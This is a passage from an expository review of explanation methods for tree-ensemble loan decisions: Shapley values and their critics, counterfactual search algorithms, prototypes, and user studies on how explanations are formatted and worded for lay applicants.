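The low income is the refused applicant's only minimal sufficient reason, yet the missed payment and the guarantor also get nonzero Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva criticized Shapley values for this kind of mismatch in a series of papers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and its companion papers call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists several ways in which Shapley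 values can conflict with this distinction, and includes an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest value.

A model that sets loan amounts shows how this can happen. Suppose it offers 10,000 to everyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, applicants with a high income get 12,000 and those with a low income get 4,000. An applicant with a guarantor and a high income is offered 10,000, and having a guarantor is enough to determine that amount. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average offer is 9,000. Learning about the guarantor first raises the expected offer by 1,000, and learning the income then changes nothing. Learning the income first raises the expected offer by 2,000 to 11,000, and learning about the guarantor then lowers it by 1,000. Averaged over the two orders, income gets +1,000 and the guarantor gets 0.

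*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from applying game theory to explanation. In a game, any group of players can cooperate, but some sets of features should not count when assigning importance. The paper concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds initial experiments in which Shapley values also gave misleading feature rankings for publicly available classifiers. It acknowledges that exact values cannot feasibly be computed for many complex classifiers, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often the problem affects large ensembles.

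Defenders of Shapley values can reply that a sufficient reason identifies facts that guarantee the output, while a Shapley value measures how much a fact moves the output away from the average when the other facts may still be unknown. Having a guarantor raises the chance of approval from 9/24 to 12/24 for an applicant about whom nothing else is known, so its Shapley value of +2/24 reflects a real effect in the model. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that, for attribution in general, it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct before stating the assumptions.

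This reply justifies the mathematics but not a common use of it. If a lender sorts the negative values and sends the applicant the top two as reasons for the refusal, the letter will mention the missed payment, although the low income alone was enough for a refusal. The reply also does little to help the applicant who was offered 10,000, because a zero for the guarantor would badly mislead someone asking why the offer is that amount.

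### How much do the numbers rule out?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what a person can conclude about a model from a local explanation. Suppose the person knows the model's class, such as trees of a certain depth, and its output for one applicant. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other applicants that was still possible before. More exactly, it must have a positive chance of doing so on a random sample of some size. This requirement is weak, since even a small restriction near the applicant satisfies it.

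Interventional SHAP values still fail to meet this requirement for trees of unlimited depth. The values depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any finite number of other people into tiny leaves that contain no such inputs, and give those people any decisions without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

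SHAP values are informative for trees of depth at most K. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and fitting a large enough sample requires all of them, so the tree can no longer match every possible set of SHAP values. This is less reassuring for ensembles, because a forest of 500 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 3,000, and the argument would then require a sample of about 2³⁰⁰⁰ people.

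The theorem assumes features with a continuous range of values, such as exact incomes, so it doesn't apply to the loan example with its three yes-or-no features. Günther and colleagues also say the result may matter little to a developer who uses SHAP to explore data or find bugs. It matters more to an applicant who wants to know how the lender would treat a slightly different application. In the same framework, a rule that guarantees the decision is informative at any depth, while a rule that is right 95% of the time is not. This difference favours sufficient reasons over attributions when someone has to rely on the explanation.

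### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two attributions, then measured how often it occurs. They report that leading methods often give conflicting attributions for the same prediction, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey cite a median rank correlation from this work of below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings) across six methods and four tasks.

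Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. In the loan example, LIME gives the missed payment and the guarantor equally large coefficients when all eight combinations have equal weight. The Shapley values differ because they weight the combinations differently. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report, including the value function and the reference cases. But the two path-dependent rows in the earlier table come from the same method, data and decisions, so an applicant could not tell from the reported assumptions which row to believe.

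Li and colleagues identify a limit on rankings that applies even when everyone agrees on the assumptions. They look for a set of features that keeps the model's output high when only those features are known, and leaves it low when only the remaining features are known. They prove that with more than three features, there are always two sets that no test based on Shapley values can compare more reliably than a coin toss. The same holds for any linear attribution method, meaning one where the attributions for a sum of models equal the sums of the attributions for each model. Intuitively, n features have 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own value, and an attribution compresses these values into n numbers. Their own method gives up linearity and did better on two standard tests of rankings. Linearity contributes to this weakness in TreeSHAP, but it also makes TreeSHAP fast by letting it process each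 tree separately.

### Separating single effects from combinations

Some of what the compression hides can be recovered by listing the effects of combinations separately. Liu and colleagues break a prediction into a baseline, a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each group of features. An interaction is whatever the group adds beyond the effects of its smaller parts. For the refused applicant, in units of 1/24:

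| Part of the prediction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Baseline | +9 |
| Income | −9 |
| Missed payment | −3 |
| Guarantor | +3 |
| Income and missed payment | +3 |
| Income and guarantor | −3 |
| Missed payment and guarantor | +3 |
| All three | −3 |

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. The missed payment has a main effect of −3. It also gets half of each of the two +3 interactions and a third of the three-way interaction of −3, for a total of −1. This total does not show that a missed payment lowers the chance of approval only if the income is high enough and there is no guarantor.

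The calculation is harder when features are correlated, because main effects and interactions are then difficult to tell apart. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, solves this for tree ensembles by adding a requirement. Within small regions of the data, each interaction must average to zero given the values of any smaller group of its features. Only one decomposition meets this requirement for a given ensemble and distribution of cases, and an interaction disappears if simpler terms can account for its effect. The TreeHFD algorithm estimates the terms from a sample of data.

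Bénard's experiments also partly support TreeSHAP. Critics had complained that nobody knew what its values estimate when features are correlated, and he found that they correspond closely to this decomposition. The match is empirical, and he describes TreeSHAP's version as noisy, with main effects that can be mixed up with interactions.

The decomposition gives developers a more complete picture than SHAP values do, but it is much longer. A model with 30 features can have 435 interactions between pairs alone. Many of them may be zero, but a lender would still have to choose which of the rest to show an applicant.

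## How do counterfactuals and similar cases explain a decision?

A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what would have prevented a refusal. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 40,000 instead of 30,000. Shapley values show only how much each feature contributed to the refusal. The contrastive explanations of formal logic identify only the features that could reverse a decision, while a counterfactual also gives their new values.

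### The nearest approval

Researchers define a counterfactual as the solution to a constrained minimisation problem. With v for the applicant's values and κ(x) for the decision on input x, a program looks for the x that

minimises d(x, v), subject to κ(x) = approve and x ∈ A.

Here d measures how hard it is to move from v to x, and A is the set of inputs the applicant could realistically reach. A common choice is d(x, v) = Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − vᵢ|, where wᵢ is how hard it is to change feature i by one unit. Counting only the number of changed features favours one large change over several small ones, while squaring each difference tends to favour several small changes.

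For a single tree, the program measures the distance from the applicant to every approval leaf and picks the nearest. A feature adds nothing to the distance if its value already meets the leaf's conditions. Otherwise, it adds the cost of reaching the closest value that does. Suppose that 10,000 of income costs 1 and that changing either yes-or-no fact costs 2. The applicant who missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000 then has two options in the original loan tree:

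| Approval leaf | What has to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| no missed payment, income at least 40,000 | payment record and income | 3 |
| missed payment, guarantor, income at least 40,000 | income | 1 |

The smallest change that would alter the decision is to earn 10,000 more. This answer is the same for any other tree that makes the same decisions, but the applicant's path through the tree can differ.

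In an ensemble, an application must reach favourable leaves in enough trees at once, and those leaves must be compatible. If one tree approves only loans under 5,000 and another only loans of at least 10,000, no application can be approved by both. The search for a counterfactual is NP-hard, so researchers have either looked for shortcuts or used general-purpose solvers.

### Changing one path at a time

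Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, shorten the search by considering only changes that would switch at least one tree from refusal to approval. Their program lists every path to approval in each tree that votes for refusal. For each path, it changes the applicant's values to satisfy the conditions, passing each threshold by a small margin ε. It then runs each changed application through the whole forest and, among those the forest approves, keeps the one that changes the applicant's values least.

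This method can miss a counterfactual that exists. In the lender's forest of three one-question trees, for example, all three vote to refuse an applicant with a low income, a missed payment and no guarantor. Following any one path to approval changes one fact and only one vote, so the program finds no counterfactual, although changing any two of the facts would get the applicant the loan.

It can also suggest needless changes, because the published formula moves every feature on the path to just past its threshold, even if the applicant's value already meets the condition. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), which uses the method because it is fast and accepts extra constraints, instead computes the smallest change needed to reach each leaf.

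Tolomei and colleagues tried their program on a forest of 1,000 trees that predicted the quality of online advertisements for Yahoo. Depending on ε, it found advice for between 58.5% and 77.4% of the low-quality ads. Yahoo's advertising staff rated 57.3% of the recommendations as helpful and only 0.4% as impossible to carry out. The raters' agreement rate was 60.4%.

### Guaranteeing the nearest answer

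Integer programming finds the nearest counterfactual and proves that no nearer one exists. It describes a problem with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Cui and colleagues applied it to tree ensembles in 2015, using one yes-or-no variable for each leaf and one for each interval between a feature's thresholds.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) uses far fewer of these variables. For each tree and each depth, one variable records whether the input turns left or right, so a tree with 32 leaves and a depth of five needs five variables for its branches. Other constraints ensure that the turns form a real path, that one set of feature values fits the paths in all the trees, and that approval gets the highest total score. The solver repeatedly splits the possibilities into groups and computes a lower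 bound on the size of the change to the input in each group. It discards a group if this bound is no smaller than the change in the best answer so far.

Parmentier and Vidal compared the methods on forests of 100 trees with a depth of up to five, using 20 cases per data set. The table gives the average time per case and, for feature tweaking, how much farther its answers were from the original input than the nearest possible answers.

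| Data set | Feature tweaking | Distance | Cui and colleagues' method | Parmentier and Vidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 3.0 s | 15.9 times | 28.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Credit card default | 29.4 s | 10.2 times | 5.5 s | 1.3 s |
| COMPAS | 22.7 s | 4.5 times | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| German credit | 16.3 s | 4.8 times | 5.1 s | 1.2 s |
| Online news | 10.1 s | 31.7 times | over 900 s | 3.0 s |
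| Student performance | no answer | – | 69.6 s | 1.1 s |

An applicant who needs 10,000 more in income but is told 48,000 may give up. The shortcut was also no faster on most of these data sets.

### A smooth copy of the forest

*FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) uses gradient descent, which improves an input in small steps by following the slope of a function. A forest has no useful slope, because its output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. FOCUS therefore replaces each question with an S-shaped curve. For the question about income, the curve sends the share 1/(1 + exp(−σ(x − 4))) of the applicant down the "at least 40,000" branch, where x is income in units of 10,000 and σ sets how steep the curve is. With σ = 2, the share is 12% at an income of 30,000 and 27% at 35,000, so gradient descent can follow the slope toward a higher income.

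The program minimises the sum of the smooth copy's score for a refusal and β times the input's distance from the applicant. The refusal score counts only while the real forest still predicts a refusal. Once the decision changes, only the distance is left to minimise, so the input moves back towards the applicant.

FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every case in its tests. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis that includes FOCUS, reports that in most experiments the method's counterfactuals were significantly closer to the original inputs than those of the alternatives. But FOCUS uses gradient descent, which can stop at an answer that is better than those immediately around it but far from the best, and the method cannot show the applicant whether this has happened.

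### What has improved since

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming, which works directly with lists of possible values and rules them out step by step. Like the born-again tree method, the program considers only which interval between thresholds an income falls into. On forests of 100 trees that average probabilities, the median time for German credit was 3.4 seconds, compared with 13.9 seconds for integer programming. These times include setting up the problem; without that step, the two methods were about equally fast. When each tree casts a single vote, a MaxSAT solver was usually fastest.

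A lender with thousands of applicants can also do most of the computation in advance. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) uses the faster version of the born-again tree method to convert the forest into a single set of blocks, each with one decision, and then stores them in a search tree that groups nearby blocks. To answer a query, the program skips any group farther away than the best block found so far. The times below are for forests of 100 trees with a depth of up to five.

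| Data set | Integer programming, 1,000 cases | Map, preparation | Map, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 619 s | 0.2 s | 1.4 s |
| FICO (credit) | 1,273 s | 0.9 s | 17.6 s |
| Breast cancer | 1,143 s | 557 s | 45 s |
| Pima (diabetes) | 42,983 s | 467 s | 32 s |

For breast cancer, the preparation saves time overall after about 500 cases. With 1,000 trees of depth ten, preparation took almost two hours, but each query took only 34 milliseconds. A version that stops after a million blocks cut the preparation time to three minutes. It can still prove an answer optimal if the nearest approval block is at least as close as any part of the input space it has not examined, and it did so in every test case.

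The same experiments confirm that feature tweaking is unreliable, since it found no answer for 41% to 93% of cases. When it did find one for COMPAS, the answer was about as close as possible, whereas Parmentier and Vidal had measured a distance 4.5 times the minimum. The two teams used different implementations, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about the method in general.

### When can an applicant use the advice?

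The nearest counterfactual may be useless if the set A allows changes that nobody can make. Parmentier and Vidal show how to write constraints that keep sex fixed, allow age only to rise, and make one change require another. For example, a new qualification can require a rise in age because it takes time to earn. The lender can also limit the total time or money that the changes take.

Lucic and Haned object to fixing the list of changeable features in advance. Developers then decide what is possible for people whose circumstances they don't know, and the restriction can hide the model's use of age, which an applicant might want to contest. A lender can address both concerns by running the search with and without the restrictions. The restricted search gives better advice, while the unrestricted one can show that being older would have been enough for approval.

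Since forests are unreliable on unusual inputs, the nearest approval may also be a combination of values that hardly any real applicant has. Parmentier and Vidal exclude such combinations with an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual cases are separated from the rest after only a few splits, so the program requires a minimum average number of splits to isolate the counterfactual. On German credit, this raised the share of plausible answers from 25% to 100%, but the average size of the change rose from 0.09 to 1.13. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not a real trade-off, since an implausible target does not help anyone. But their cut-off also excludes the most unusual 10% of training cases with the desired outcome, so an applicant may be told to change more than the model requires.

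It is unclear how often unrestricted counterfactuals are implausible. On the credit card data, none were plausible in Parmentier and Vidal's study, but 70% were in the solver comparison by Khouna and colleagues. Both studies used isolation forests to assess plausibility.

Changes can have side effects. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets their years with their employer to zero, and that may be another feature in the model. The order can also matter, because a degree may make it easier to earn more. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Kanamori and colleagues that chooses the changes and their order together. It estimates how hard the changes are to make, taking into account how the features affect each other. This requires knowledge of cause and effect that lenders rarely have. Even a correct counterfactual predicts only what the model will do. Tolomei and colleagues point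 out that changing an ad can improve its prediction without improving the ad. An applicant can likewise get approved without becoming more likely to repay.

Finally, the model may change before the applicant returns. The nearest counterfactual lies at the edge of approval, so a small change in a threshold can invalidate it. If the lender retrains its tree and the income threshold rises to 42,000, an applicant who has raised their income to 40,000 is refused again. Advice to reach 45,000 would still have worked, but it would have required a raise of 15,000 instead of 10,000. Such a margin does not help if the new tree uses different questions, which could well happen because trees are unstable. Vidal and Ferry list robustness to model updates as a property that trustworthy counterfactuals should have, but Khouna and colleagues still leave it to future work. A lender could avoid the problem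 by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

### Do people prefer the nearest counterfactual?

All these methods assume that a smaller distance means better advice. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with imaginary loan refusals. They trained a decision tree on five features, took counterfactuals from its approval leaves, and asked people to choose between two at a time.

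In a pilot study with 20 online workers, participants chose the counterfactual with the smaller unweighted distance in 63.81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They chose the alternative, which was always better under the researchers' own weights, only 36.29% of the time. Their comments showed that a common set of weights did not work because they disagreed about how hard each change was. One participant ranked a change in education as the hardest of the five, while another put it in the middle.

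The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 participants in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, participants made 25 choices, which a statistical model used to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, they chose between the option with the smaller unweighted distance and the one that was closer by their own weights, and they picked the latter 80.2% of the time.

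The loan tree shows why personal weights matter. An applicant with a missed payment, no guarantor and an income of 30,000 needs 10,000 more income and either a guarantor or a clean record. Both options cost 3 with the costs used earlier, but someone with a willing relative will prefer to find a guarantor, while someone with nobody to ask will prefer to wait until the missed payment is more than a year old.

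Participants also had limits on the changes they would accept. One would not consider a credit score above 780 because it would take years of punctual payments, and another ruled out raising their income by more than 20%. Rounding the numbers made no difference, as people chose the rounded version 50.64% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights into a model that discards unacceptable options, then picks the closest of the rest. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but they had developed it from the same study. They recruited participants largely through a university's mailing lists and personal contacts, and no participant had to carry out the changes they chose.

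In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven standard metrics, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original case and the distance from real cases, with ratings from 167 online participants. The 85 counterfactuals came from boosted-tree models that predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, a person's level of obesity, or whether a person has heart disease. Each participant judged whether 12 of them were accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

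Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. It measures how much closer the counterfactual is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings, and the other six metrics' correlations were all below 0.1 in size. Combining metrics helped little. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations in several kinds of prediction model, and most predicted the ratings worse than the average rating would have.

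The results also differed by subject. For mushrooms, larger and more numerous changes went with lower numbers on the rating scale, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes. For obesity, they conclude that people preferred more comprehensive explanations. Both conclusions are doubtful because 1 on the scale meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing the numbers. If they did not reverse them, the results suggest the opposite preference for each subject. The overall correlations are weak either way, but with 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong effects within each subject.

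The two newer studies give reason to doubt the habit of ranking methods by distance alone, but neither shows that counterfactuals are unhelpful. Choudhury and colleagues cite two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with more than 330 participants in total, in which counterfactuals helped people predict a system's decisions better than causal explanations or no explanation did. A solver that finds the nearest counterfactual is still useful, because it can account for how hard each change is for a particular applicant, and for any limits on what they can change, if the lender asks for this information.

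### Explaining a decision with similar cases

A lender can also point to past applicants whom the model treats like the current one. A forest provides its own measure of similarity, which Haddouchi and Berrado trace to a paper by Liaw and Wiener. For a forest of T trees, it is the share of trees in which two cases reach the same leaf:

s(x, x′) = (1/T) Σ 1[x and x′ reach the same leaf in tree t]

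In the forest of three one-question trees, the applicant with a low income, a missed payment and a guarantor has a similarity of 2/3 to someone who differs only in having no guarantor. Incomes of 41,000 and 200,000 count as the same, but incomes of 39,000 and 41,000 count as different. The measure therefore reflects the distinctions the forest makes, which may not match a person's idea of similar applicants.

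*Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) uses this kind of similarity to find typical cases, or prototypes, for each outcome. A simple method starts with the case that is most similar on average to all the others with the same outcome, then keeps adding the case that most improves the average similarity to the nearest prototype. For example, the three-tree forest refuses 49 of the lender's 100 past applicants. The first prototype among them has a high income, a missed payment and no guarantor, and gives an average similarity of 0.81. Adding an applicant with a low income, a missed payment and no guarantor raises the average to 0.94. Vidal and Ferry describe another method, by Bien and Tibshirani, that also chooses the number of prototypes. It penalises each prototype, each case with no prototype of its own outcome nearby, and each case close to a prototype of a different outcome.

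A later version of *Tree Space Prototypes* reports a user study in which people predicted a tree ensemble's output better with prototypes than with Shapley values. But predicting a model's output is a different task from understanding one's own refusal. The applicant with a low income and a guarantor shares only the missed payment with the first prototype, so they might conclude that the missed payment alone led to the refusal. In fact, this forest would have approved them with a higher income.

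Past cases can also guide the search for a counterfactual. LIRE, a method by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, considers only combinations of leaves that at least one training example has reached. In the tests for *Counterfactual Maps*, LIRE answered 1,000 queries in under 24 seconds on every data set and always found a valid counterfactual. However, its counterfactuals were on average between 1.1 and 3.4 times as far from the original input as the nearest ones.

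## How should an explanation be shown and worded for people without technical training?

A lender that has found a correct counterfactual or sufficient reason still has to decide how to present it. It could send the refused applicant a drawing of the tree, a few sentences or a chart. Each format makes some questions easy to answer and leads to different misreadings.

### What lay people thought of twelve formats

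For *EUCA*, researchers in Vancouver interviewed 32 adults with no training in machine learning, for about an hour each. The interviews covered four imaginary uses of AI: pricing a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and learning to identify birds for an exam. Participants received twelve cards. Eight showed types of explanation, including a bar chart of feature importance, a counterfactual, a set of rules and a decision tree, and four gave background, such as the system's accuracy. For each goal, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction, participants picked and ranked the cards they found most useful.

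All participants understood the bar chart intuitively, and they picked it on 143 of 248 occasions. People liked that trees showed the decision process, and they used neighbouring branches to work out what would lead to a different result. But several found even a tree with two features and two levels confusing. One participant called the tree the most logical format but would not use it to explain a house price to family, saying, "I don't want to rack their brains too much." A flow chart did no better than the tree. In the bird and car tasks, which used pictures, quite a few participants ignored the structure of the tree and the flow chart and looked only at the highlighted parts of the image.

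Many participants wanted to find their own case in the tree and cared little about the rest. One said, "The only thing we need is to indicate my own position." Others suggested hiding the deeper branches, or the whole tree, until the user clicks for more. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) draws a tree to explain one prediction and marks two paths, one for the case and one for a counterfactual, so a refused applicant could see where the two separate.

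Participants found written rules easier to pass on than trees, because rules resemble the way a person would explain something. But some thought the rules were instructions that people had given to the AI. Loan applicants could likewise assume that a manager chose the 40,000 threshold, when a program learned it from past loans.

The *EUCA* researchers dropped a table version of the rules after the first five interviews because participants struggled with it. But the business students tested by Huysmans and colleagues did better with tables than with any other format. Neither result shows whether tables would work for loan applicants. Five interviews are very few, and the *EUCA* researchers recorded people's opinions about mock-ups, not whether they read them correctly. The business students were used to working with figures.

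### Wording a surprising decision

The simplest way to put a tree's prediction into words is to list the conditions on the path that led to it. *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) adds a sentence addressing what the reader may have expected instead.

Their program looks for such conflicts in the training data by comparing how common each outcome is overall with how common it is among cases that share one feature value. It finds a conflict if that value makes the tree's prediction look unlikely, or if it seems relevant but does not appear on the path. When several values qualify, the program picks the one with the strongest contrast.

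Take the applicant who missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000. Half of the lender's 100 past applicants got a loan, but 14 of the 20 with a guarantor did, so this applicant might well expect an approval. With the original loan tree, the text would be roughly:

> You might expect applicants with a guarantor to get a loan, since 70% of them did. But among applicants who missed a payment and earn less than 40,000, the system refuses those with a guarantor.

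The second sentence repeats the path, including conditions that were unnecessary for the refusal. The program would produce a better text from the smaller loan tree, where this applicant's path contains only the low income. The applicant would read that the guarantor had no effect in this situation and that the system refuses people who earn less than 40,000. A lender could get this better text from either tree by first shortening the path with the procedure of Izza and colleagues.

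Maruf and colleagues tested their texts on 83 people, most of them in Australia. Participants played either the director of a childcare centre, where a tree predicted which children would get a place, or a sales representative of a telecommunications company, where a tree predicted which customers would leave. They guessed what the tree would predict, saw its prediction and then compared two texts, one that addressed a conflict and one that gave only the path. The table shows how often they preferred each.

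| What might surprise the reader | Childcare: conflict text – path only | Telecoms: conflict text – path only |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome looked unlikely | 33 – 12 | 46 – 21 |
| A different outcome looked more likely | 33 – 13 | 23 – 6 |
| A different outcome looked more likely, because of a feature that had no effect | 38 – 14 | 34 – 31 |
| The outcome was no surprise, but a feature that seemed to support it had no effect | 8 – 6 | 14 – 20 |
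| **All comparisons** | **112 – 45** | **117 – 78** |

In the remaining 48 childcare and 57 telecoms comparisons, participants liked both texts equally or liked neither. Participants therefore generally liked the extra sentence when the outcome was surprising, but not when the only surprise was that a feature had no effect.

Participants' ratings also depended on whether the prediction matched their own guess. In the telecoms version, they preferred the conflict text only when the prediction contradicted their guess. In the childcare version, after such a contradiction, they rated the conflict text 3.61 out of 5 for helping them understand the system's reasoning, compared with 2.66 for the path text. When the guess matched the prediction, they found slightly more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information in the conflict text. These results favour the longer conflict text for loan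 refusals, since most applicants presumably hope to get the loan.

However, the participants had seen the relevant percentages before they read the texts, so the experiment partly created the expectations that the texts addressed. A real applicant may be surprised for a different reason, such as having had a loan from the same bank before. The conflict texts were also longer, averaging 60 words compared with 29. Length alone cannot explain the preferences, because participants did not prefer the longer texts in every row of the table.

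### Letting people choose what to ask

A lender can avoid guessing what surprised someone by letting them ask. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users’ views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, had 89 people, nearly all in North America, imagine being three patients whose risk of a coronary event a tree had rated as high or low. For each patient, participants read the path in words and received a goal, which was to understand the prediction, change it or keep it. They then chose at least three of six follow-up questions:

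- Which factors does the system use?
- Which factors does it not use?
- Why didn't I get the other prediction?
- What would change my prediction?
- What would leave it the same?
- What if one particular factor changed?

"What would change my prediction?" was the top choice for people who wanted to understand or change the prediction, and the second choice for those who wanted to keep it. For the goal of changing the prediction, participants rated the answer to this question 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.12 for the path. For the goal of understanding the prediction, the path scored 5.90, and no other answer was significantly more useful. Each goal was paired with a different patient, so the patients' circumstances may explain some of these differences. But the result fits the earlier argument that applicants need more than the path.

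To answer "Why didn't I get the other prediction?", the program follows the path and finds the condition that most reduces the chance of the other outcome. In the original loan tree, the approval rate drops most at the low-income condition, so the answer would correctly name income. But like the Saabas shortcut, which uses the same changes along the path, this method can give a different answer if the tree's questions come in a different order.

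### Conclusions that a chart does not support

People can learn to use attribution charts quickly. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten machine learning experts to produce and interpret charts in a no-code program. All 20 succeeded with permutation importance, 18 with partial dependence and 16 with SHAP values. Novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

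Someone who can read a chart may still draw conclusions it does not support. In the *EUCA* interviews, one participant saw a chart about diabetes risk in which body weight had a longer bar than exercise, and decided to eat differently instead of going to the gym. The chart showed how much each factor had contributed to the prediction, not how changing either would affect the risk.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this kind of mistake with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The model was a neural network, but its SHAP charts look the same as those for a forest. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. All nine correctly read from the chart which features had mattered most, but four also assumed that it showed how the score would respond if a feature changed. One reasoned that because three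 features had negative bars, their values must be too low and should go up. However, a value with a negative bar could just as well be too high.

Showing more explanations did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw the SHAP chart next to a counterfactual and a set of curves, they tended to pick one favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often also failed to correct the original mistake, because it never told people why the first chart could not answer their question.

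Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that does so. If someone looking at a SHAP chart asks what to change, the chatbot first explains that the chart only covers contributions to the current score, then shows an explanation that answers the question. They tested it online with 316 people. Half saw SHAP charts, and half saw individual conditional expectation curves, which show how one applicant's score would change if one feature changed. Within each half, some people saw only the explanation, some used a limited chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show, and some used the full version. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot, and could choose "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer.

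| Questions | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart contains the answer | 67.6% correct | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP chart does not contain the answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves do not contain the answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without help, people recognised fewer than a third of the questions that could not be answered from the SHAP chart. With the full chatbot, they recognised more than twice that share, but still got about a third of these questions wrong. Their scores also rose on questions that the chart did cover, which would not have happened if the chatbot had simply taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. The chatbot groups spent five to six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least ten questions, which is more effort than many applicants would make after a refusal.

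More than three quarters of the questions people typed were requests for something that the explanation they were shown did not contain. For SHAP charts, the most common of these requests was for advice on what to change.

### Explanations written by language models

Maruf and colleagues used fixed templates, so their program could insert only facts from the data and the tree. A language model writes more naturally and can respond to any question, but it can also add claims that aren't in either. Given the applicant's path, it might write, "Your missed payment suggests that you have trouble managing money, and your income leaves little room for repayments." This sounds like something a loan officer would say. But the loan tree only compares the applicant's income with a number, and it has no test for how well they manage money or whether they have room for repayments.

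Such additions are hard for an applicant to notice because they make the explanation more coherent. Like the longer rules that some people found more convincing, they can make the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

Xuan and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting what the language model does. It interprets the person's question and picks a method from a fixed list. Ordinary programs then compute the values and draw the charts, and the language model puts the result into words with the help of prepared notes on what each method can and cannot show. This keeps invented numbers out of the charts, but the sentences around them could still contain some. The experiment measured what people learned from the chatbot, but not how often its wording was wrong.

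For a tree, a lender can add its own check by requiring the language model to list every fact that its text gives as a reason, and having a program reject the text if any listed fact is not in the sufficient reason. The list could be incomplete, so a template is safer for a letter that must by law give the true reasons. The template's wording may be stiff, but someone can check it once and use it for every applicant.

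### One refusal in three formats

The refused applicant could receive the original loan tree with their own branch in bold:

- **Missed a payment in the last year?**
  - No: approve if income is at least 40,000, otherwise refuse
  - **Yes: is there a guarantor?**
    - No: refuse
    - **Yes: is income at least 40,000?**
      - Yes: approve
      - **No: refuse**

The lender could instead write two sentences:

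> We refused your application because your income is below 40,000, and we refuse all applicants with an income below that amount. We would have approved your application if your income had been at least 40,000 and everything else, including your guarantor, had stayed the same.

Or it could send a chart of the interventional SHAP values, which start from the average approval rate of 50% and add up to this applicant's 0%:

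```
Income           ████████████  −59 points
Missed payment   ██            −12 points
Guarantor        ████          +21 points
```

The formats answer different questions:

| The applicant's question | Marked branch | Sentences | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the program check, and in what order? | yes | no | no |
| Which fact was enough for the refusal? | only by comparing branches | yes | no |
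| What would have got me the loan? | yes, from the next branch | yes | no |
| Would a clean payment record have been enough? | yes, from another branch | yes | no |
| Could I earn 40,000 and do without the guarantor? | yes, from another branch | no | no |
| How did each fact move me from the average? | no | no | yes |

The applicant can get the most answers from the branch but has to find them there, and *EUCA* participants struggled with smaller trees than this one. The sentences answer the most urgent questions directly and are easy to repeat to a partner or an adviser. The chart is the easiest to misuse, because the bar for the missed payment may lead the applicant to wait for a clean record, which would not get them the loan. A sensible letter would begin with the sentences and offer the marked tree to anyone who wants to explore other options. The chart is more useful to a credit analyst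 comparing applicants.

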